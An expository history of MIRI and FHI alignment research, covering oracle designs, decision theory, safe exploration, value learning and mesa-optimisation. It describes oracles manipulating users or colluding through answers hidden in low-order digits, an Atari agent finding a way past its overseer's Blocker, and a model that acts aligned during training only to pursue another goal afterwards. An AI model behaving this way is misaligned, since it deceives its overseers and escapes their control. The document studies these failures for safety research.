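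Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that death is near and certain. The patient gives up hope and dies, so the forecast is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. People can't always catch such answers by asking for the machine's reasons, because there may be too many to check. The full reason for a chess computer's move, for example, may be a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky concluded that a planning oracle would need almost the same specialists as an agent.

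The two sides disagreed less about whether an oracle would be dangerous than about how much work it would save. *Thinking inside the box* doesn't treat question-answering as safe in itself, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was not calling an oracle impossible. In the comments on his 2008 post, he said he reconsidered the idea every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked how much safety it would add. His answer assumed a "Friendly Oracle AI" whose designers had skipped none of the theory. Bostrom also became more guarded. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his book, he thought it was unclear whether oracles were safer than systems that carry out commands or act on their own.

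Researchers still pursue the general idea. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

### The counterfactual oracle

In later work, Armstrong tried to remove the oracle's motive for manipulation. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. The paper lists Armstrong under FHI with a footnote to MIRI, and O'Rourke, who was at the Australian National University, has a footnote to FHI. Armstrong's double affiliation therefore appears in his research as well as in MIRI's newsletter.

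Their main design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows.

1. People ask about something that they can measure later, such as a share price in three months. Call its value F.
2. The oracle writes down an answer, *o*.
3. A chance event E, called an erasure, occurs with a small probability. If it does, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
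4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, *o*),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest estimate. One such rule is −(F − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. The oracle can earn something only in worlds where nobody reads its answer, so a persuasive message is worth nothing to it. Its best answer is the average value of F that it expects given an erasure. The erasure can be rare, because its probability changes the size of the expected reward but not which answer is best.

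Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were erased, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When a forecast was published, investors reacted to it, and the company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, publishing the forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts, would instead learn to predict 10.5, because publishing that forecast makes it true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle is less accurate when its forecasts are published, but it has no incentive to move the market.

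The design's main weakness as a tool is that, as Armstrong put it in *Contest*, a 2019 LessWrong post, the answer may concern a world that we don't inhabit. People must also be ready to produce the true answer after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased, or there is no result to compare that answer with. They can't simply ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

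Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions that fit these limits. In his own example, a funder with a million AI safety projects to choose from promises that, after an erasure, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) gave the highest marks to entries in which the oracle speeds up difficult human work by predicting what people would have produced without it. One entry asked for the best posts that would appear on a forum for AI safety research.

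Armstrong and O'Rourke also described a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be harmless. Because people read its answers, the oracle can still prefer a self-fulfilling forecast, but the short list gives it little chance to persuade them. Splitting a long answer among several such oracles brings the danger back. For example, if five bits are safe, two oracles could each supply half of the ten bits needed to pick one of 1,024 answers. The two halves might together form a dangerous message unless people can check the first before asking for the second.

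### What the oracle must not care about

The counterfactual design has to keep the oracle from influencing the automatic scorer. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objected that this shifts the problem to building a scoring system that a superintelligence can't corrupt. A defender suggested a very simple scorer that only measures the distance between the answer and recorded data. Such a scorer leaves less to attack, but its simplicity doesn't prove that the machine and its surroundings are secure.

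Another worry was that an oracle might stumble on a dangerous message while still learning by trial and error. Defenders thought this extremely unlikely because nothing rewards such messages. The critic replied that rewards are also rare, so learning could be very slow, and that the zero rewards for published answers might teach the oracle the wrong lesson. A simple remedy that came out of the discussion is to leave episodes with published answers out of the training.

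Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) put the erasure inside the world model that the machine uses for planning, so the machine plans for an imagined world in which nobody reads the answer.

The most serious objection concerns how the oracle reasons about other machines. The design assumes that the oracle cares only about its score on the present question, but an intelligent oracle might expect nearly identical versions of itself to face similar questions. Armstrong himself recognized that two counterfactual oracles could each hide, in the least significant digits of an answer, the design of an AI that would take over and give the other oracle the maximum reward. Each oracle would gain only from the other's message, so an oracle that considers only what its own message causes has no reason to send one. But an oracle that reasons "whatever I decide, the other decides too"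 does have a reason. Commenters therefore noted that the design seems to need causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, and that it may fail if the oracle is "updateless".

A contest entry raised a related problem, in which the user asks the oracle to predict the message that the user would send back from a week in the future if the oracle stayed silent. If a hostile AI takes over during that silent week, it can write the message, and the oracle will deliver it to the present. A commenter pointed out that with overlapping forecasts, such messages could travel back much further. Someone proposed not using week-long oracles for a week after any erasure. The commenter called this a big improvement, but a message can still travel back one step. Another commenter noted that the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain power in a world that never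 came about. Updateless decision theory recommends some sacrifices of that kind.

### Updateless decisions and Sleeping Beauty

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best before it knew anything about its situation, rather than choosing the act that is best given what it now knows. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Paying after tails looks like a pure loss, but before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

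Both groups took from this theory the idea of choosing a policy in advance and the idea that agents who reason identically in effect make one decision. Armstrong applied both ideas to observers who don't know which of several identical observers they are, and first published the result, anthropic decision theory, in 2011. He presented it as a special case of Dai's more general theory.

His central case is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second, so she can't tell which awakening she is in. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should assign to tails when she wakes. "Halfers" answer ½ because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer ⅔ because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

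Armstrong asked instead what Sleeping Beauty should do. At each awakening, somebody offers her a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Her awakenings are identical, so she buys either every time or never. Whether she should buy at a given price depends on how she values the gains from her other awakenings.

| | After heads | After tails | Expected gain | Buys if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
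| She adds up the gains | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | 1 − 1.5*x* | *x* is below ⅔ |
| She averages the gains | −*x* | 1 − *x* | ½ − *x* | *x* is below ½ |

At a price of 0.6, she expects to gain 0.1 if she adds and to lose 0.1 if she averages. Both rows use the ordinary probability of a fair coin. The method determines her decision but not which probability is correct. The price she accepts doesn't show what she believes, because a thirder who counts only the ticket in her hand will pay up to ⅔, and so will a halfer who counts both tickets after tails.

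The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" puzzle, in which two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who uses thirder reasoning will be almost certain of the larger universe before anyone has done an experiment, which seems absurd. On Armstrong's account, an agent who adds up the gains of all the observers facing the same choice will bet as if almost certain, because a trillion times as many observers win the bet if the larger universe is real. An agent who averages the gains will bet at even odds. The apparent overconfidence about physics can thus come from a view about whose gains count. Armstrong's account does not say what to believe about the universe.

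### Functional decision theory and the paper with Levinstein

Armstrong could assume exact copies of an agent, but MIRI wanted a theory for agents in general, including those that others predict or simulate. In "Functional Decision Theory" (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best results everywhere that function is computed.

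They applied this to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place, and its followers usually leave with $1,000. A functional decision theorist reasons that the predictor has already computed the same function that produces the choice, so a different choice would have meant a different prediction. They therefore take only the second box and usually get $1 million.

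Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, but it disagrees with functional decision theory in another MIRI example. A householder fears that termites have done $1 million of damage. An honest predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential reasoner pays because, once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites. A functional reasoner refuses, because her policy can't affect the termites and a policy of paying would only lose her $1,000 when the house is sound.

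The theory depends on an agent working out what would follow if its algorithm gave an output that it doesn't in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not have a general method for doing this. For a fixed program, that supposition is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if a program choosing between $5 and $10 proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, and take the $5 for that reason. Armstrong's cases avoid the difficulty because he stipulates which decisions are linked.

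Ben Levinstein directly linked the two groups by writing "Cheating Death in Damascus" with Soares. They released the paper in March 2017, after Levinstein had left FHI, so it is a personal link and not a joint publication of the institutes.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from an old story. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or pay a little to flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in the right city. A causal reasoner can't settle on a plan, because whichever city he chooses, he then has reason to think Death is there and wishes to be in the other. A functional reasoner sees that his decision procedure fixes Death's prediction either way, so he stays and saves the fare. In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the man can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict. A causal reasoner won't pay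 for it, because wherever he believes Death is, one of the cities seems to offer at least an even chance of survival for free. A functional reasoner buys the coin and survives half the time.

The *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, published this paper in 2020. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper for another journal, reported in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he had recommended major revisions, but that the editors rejected the paper because serious problems remained after an earlier round of review.

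Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong, and one of his objections concerns blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it quiet for a single payment of $1. You should obviously pay. But under functional decision theory, refusing can be the right choice, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz answers that this is irrelevant once you have been threatened, since you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

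Defenders reply that a decision procedure should be judged by how its users fare overall, and that people known to refuse are threatened less often. Schwarz can accept this and still say that a useful disposition sometimes produces an irrational act. The two sides disagree only in a narrow range of cases, however. If ruin costs $1 million and people who pay are always threatened, a policy of refusing does better only if people who refuse are threatened less than one time in a million. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, or threatens everybody, functional decision theory also recommends paying the dollar.

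## Where the two groups' approaches diverged

MIRI and FHI's joint work up to 2016 was mostly theoretical. Afterwards, FHI's technical researchers experimented more with learning systems, while MIRI kept looking for mathematics it thought those systems lacked. The groups also came to differ over what advanced AI would look like and whether to publish their results. Their approaches always overlapped, and Armstrong worked on both.

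### Theory and experiments

MIRI's agent foundations programme studied reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Such a reasoner has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, and it must reason about itself and model a world larger than it is. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wanted solutions to these problems to help people think coherently about safe AI, as mathematicians learned to think about infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians could not have coherently explained why eight plus infinity is still infinity. Soares did not expect the solutions to show anyone directly how to build a safe AI. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) still put these problems first among its five categories of alignment research.

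At FHI, Evans ran an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked in *Trial without Error* whether an AI can learn by trial and error without ever making a disastrous mistake. Evans and two of his three co-authors were at Oxford, and FHI paid for part of the work.

In the experiment, a person watched a learning agent play an Atari game, slowed down so that the person could keep up. Whenever the agent was about to cause a "catastrophe", the person blocked the move, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

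| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone cut the number sharply but never to zero. In Pong this was because the agent kept forgetting. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so it occasionally made the mistake again and had to relearn to avoid it.

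Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by getting past the Blocker. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise that position. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training data, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

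They also worked out why the method would not scale. In Pong the person needed 0.8 seconds for each observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = about 4.4 hours.

An agent that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes would attempt one about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year.

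MIRI doubted that work of this kind would be enough. Soares wrote that even large gains in the reliability of current systems would leave an advanced AI built on similar principles too opaque to align. The Road Runner result somewhat supports that view because the agent found a weakness that its overseers had not foreseen. But the experiment also revealed the weakness and quantified the labour that a better method would have to save.

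FHI's other main interest was value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants. Suppose a woman always refuses cake. She may dislike cake and act sensibly, love cake and always do the opposite of what would get her some, or want nothing at all and refuse out of habit. Each explanation fits everything she does, so further observation won't show which is correct.

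In the paper's terms, a person has a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour, well or badly. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(R). For any planner, define an opposite planner −*p* that treats each reward function as the original planner would treat its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R).

A person who pursues R behaves identically to one who wants the exact opposite but is always exactly wrong about how to get it. If an AI observed a person pursuing R and chose the second explanation, it would work against everything that person wanted.

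Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. An explanation that reverses a person's goals is about as short as the original, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Absurd explanations, such as one in which the person wants nothing, are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the sensible explanation is longer than these, because it has to record every human bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

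People often agree when they guess what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and acting sensibly, which they did not learn from observation alone. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, so the theorem limits value learning without ruling it out.

The theorem is also hard to assign to one institute. Sören Mindermann, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, did the work at FHI, but Armstrong gave MIRI as a second affiliation and MIRI helped to pay for the research. MIRI also had its own machine learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", and held three workshops on machine learning and safety in Berkeley between August and December 2016. Topics included how to penalise an AI for side effects, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once someone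 tries to maximise it. William Saunders, then at Google, attended in October, the year before *Trial without Error* came out.

MIRI (2017) then announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new work involved writing software. Soares described a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method most neural networks use to learn, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the network's errors. He wanted a method that was as widely useful but designed from the start so that people could understand and direct it. FHI's experimenters also wrote software, but they were trying to make existing learning methods safer.

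### One agent or many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, worked at FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he questioned an assumption behind most work on off switches, that a superintelligent AI would be a single agent with a goal. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he mentioned that he had already presented the argument at OpenAI, DeepMind and FHI, and to rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

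Drexler started from how people make AI systems. Research and development consists of many separate tasks, and AI can automate them one at a time. AI development is itself research and development, so automating more of it speeds up the creation of better AI. This doesn't require any single machine to rewrite itself. The result could be a large set of services that together can do any task, including creating new services. Translation was one of his examples. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about the world, but its task is only to produce the translated text.

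Each service might be a rational agent in a narrow sense, but a system made up of such agents need not maximise a utility function of its own, just as an economy need not have a goal because its firms do. People could therefore have superintelligent abilities before anyone built a superintelligent agent, and could use them to limit the danger from one. Drexler also thought that collusion between superintelligent oracles, which had troubled critics of Armstrong's counterfactual design, would be fragile and easy to disrupt. He acknowledged that the services could still help people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build.

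In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, found them important but doubted many of Drexler's conclusions. His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Combining services for new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world, and a service that could do this for any task might have long-term goals.

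A defender of Drexler replied that the coordinating service could also consist of limited parts, and that people would keep making the important decisions, with AI as their adviser. Ngo answered that a person who only approves an AI's plans is like a company's board of directors, while the AI is like the chief executive. Wei Dai, who had attended MIRI workshops, objected that dangerous services could well arrive before protective ones, because they may need only narrow technical skill, whereas protecting people may need broad judgement. Both objections apply to Drexler's forecast that current AI development can continue all the way to superintelligence without agents taking over, not to his description of that development.

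MIRI had its own reason, based on evolution, to expect agents with goals. Soares noted that evolution selected people only for passing on their genes, yet people pursue other aims and use birth control. Training a machine might go wrong in the same way. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea in detail.

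Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for a network that does well on the programmers' objective. If the network it finds also searches among plans, that network is a second optimiser, which they called a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word for "below". Its objective may differ from the one used in training. Making the two match is the "inner alignment" problem. "Outer alignment" is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want.

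Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which during training. If the programmers then put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, except that the goals in question are a machine's rather than a person's. But researchers can distinguish the agent's two possible goals by testing it with blue doors, whereas no amount of watching the woman would show what she thinks of cake.

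A capable model could spoil such a test. Evan Hubinger explained how in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose a model's goal is to reach a green arrow in a maze, but it works out that training rewards reaching the end of the maze and will change any model that does otherwise. It then has a reason to go to the end of the maze until training is over, and to the arrow afterwards. Hubinger did not think that continuing to train the model after release would fully solve the problem, because the model always acts in a new situation before anyone can correct it, and some actions can't be undone.

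If he is right, a service trained for one limited task could still contain a goal that nobody chose. The paper shows only that this is possible. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces such optimisers were very poorly understood, and that ordinary image classifiers are generally not optimisers.

FHI's own researchers also disagreed about agents. *Drexler on AI Risk* points out that Drexler was arguing against a view that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky had promoted.

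Large language models soon gave both sides new evidence. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the report missed foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, and left the impression that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each job. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated but thought his abstract model still fitted quite well. Companies do sell these models as services. They have also built agents on them, and the copies of a model have far more in common than Drexler's separate services would have had, which is closer to what his critics expected.

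### Open papers and private research

FHI wanted other researchers to take up its subjects. Sandberg says it would typically adopt a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, and move on once others had established the field. In 2016 its staff went to the main machine learning conferences to seek what FHI called "deeper integration with the wider ML community". FHI met regularly with DeepMind and later joined the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had set up to discuss good practice.

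MIRI took the opposite approach in November 2018, when Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it specifically decided to release them. His main worry was that ideas about how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. Some ideas carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make any computer faster. But probability theory, which can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph, helped people discover the machine learning methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find.

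He also reported that the worry was already slowing MIRI down. Researchers avoided whole lines of thought because they had not checked whether the results would be safe to publish, and they said they thought more freely at closed retreats. Finally, he believed outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which became widely useful only after James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

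Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, raise money, get criticism from visitors and collaborate with outsiders working on the same problems. He expected MIRI to face most of these difficulties in full. The policy also left outsiders with little ability to check whether the private work was going well, and his evidence that it helped came from the researchers themselves.

Soares thought MIRI should work directly on the hardest questions because most people who worried about advanced AI were already doing outreach or choosing problems that would draw others into the field. His example of an outsider working directly on the core problem was Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) likewise describes MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce. This division of labour is a reason to have both kinds of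 institute, although Soares did not mention FHI.

The policy did not cover everything. Agent foundations work continued in public. MIRI also told donors about the learned-optimisation paper, then titled "The Inner Alignment Problem", before it was finished, and announced the finished paper in June 2019.

### Contacts after 2016

Nobody from FHI appears in MIRI's workshop archive after June 2016. This is weak evidence that the groups drifted apart, because the archive omits MIRI's visit to Oxford in May 2016 and ends in July 2018. Some people who worked with FHI are also listed under other employers. For example, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford, who wrote *Trial without Error* with the Oxford researchers, took part in a MIRI workshop in November 2017.

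The learned-optimisation paper is better evidence of contact, but not of a joint project. MIRI supported the research. One of the authors, Scott Garrabrant, worked there, and Hubinger attended a July 2018 workshop for research interns as a MIRI participant. He had also been an intern with Christiano at OpenAI, and by 2021 he was a research fellow at MIRI. The paper gives no affiliations, so it doesn't connect the other three authors, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, with FHI. It thanks Armstrong, Drexler and Toby Ord for comments on drafts, so FHI researchers were still commenting on MIRI-funded work three years after the last joint event in the archive.

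### Closure in Oxford and a new strategy in Berkeley

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. By then Armstrong had co-founded Aligned AI, a company in Oxford. Evans went on to lead Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley that experiments on language models.

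MIRI's private research made less progress than Soares had hoped, and in 2020 MIRI began to move away from it. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This reversed its position from 2018, when Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence or persuade anyone. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

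Bostrom disagreed in a 2026 working paper. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly until such a system was within reach and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today, so it doesn't address the objection that the risk is wrong for the sake of later generations, whose interests had been among FHI's main concerns.
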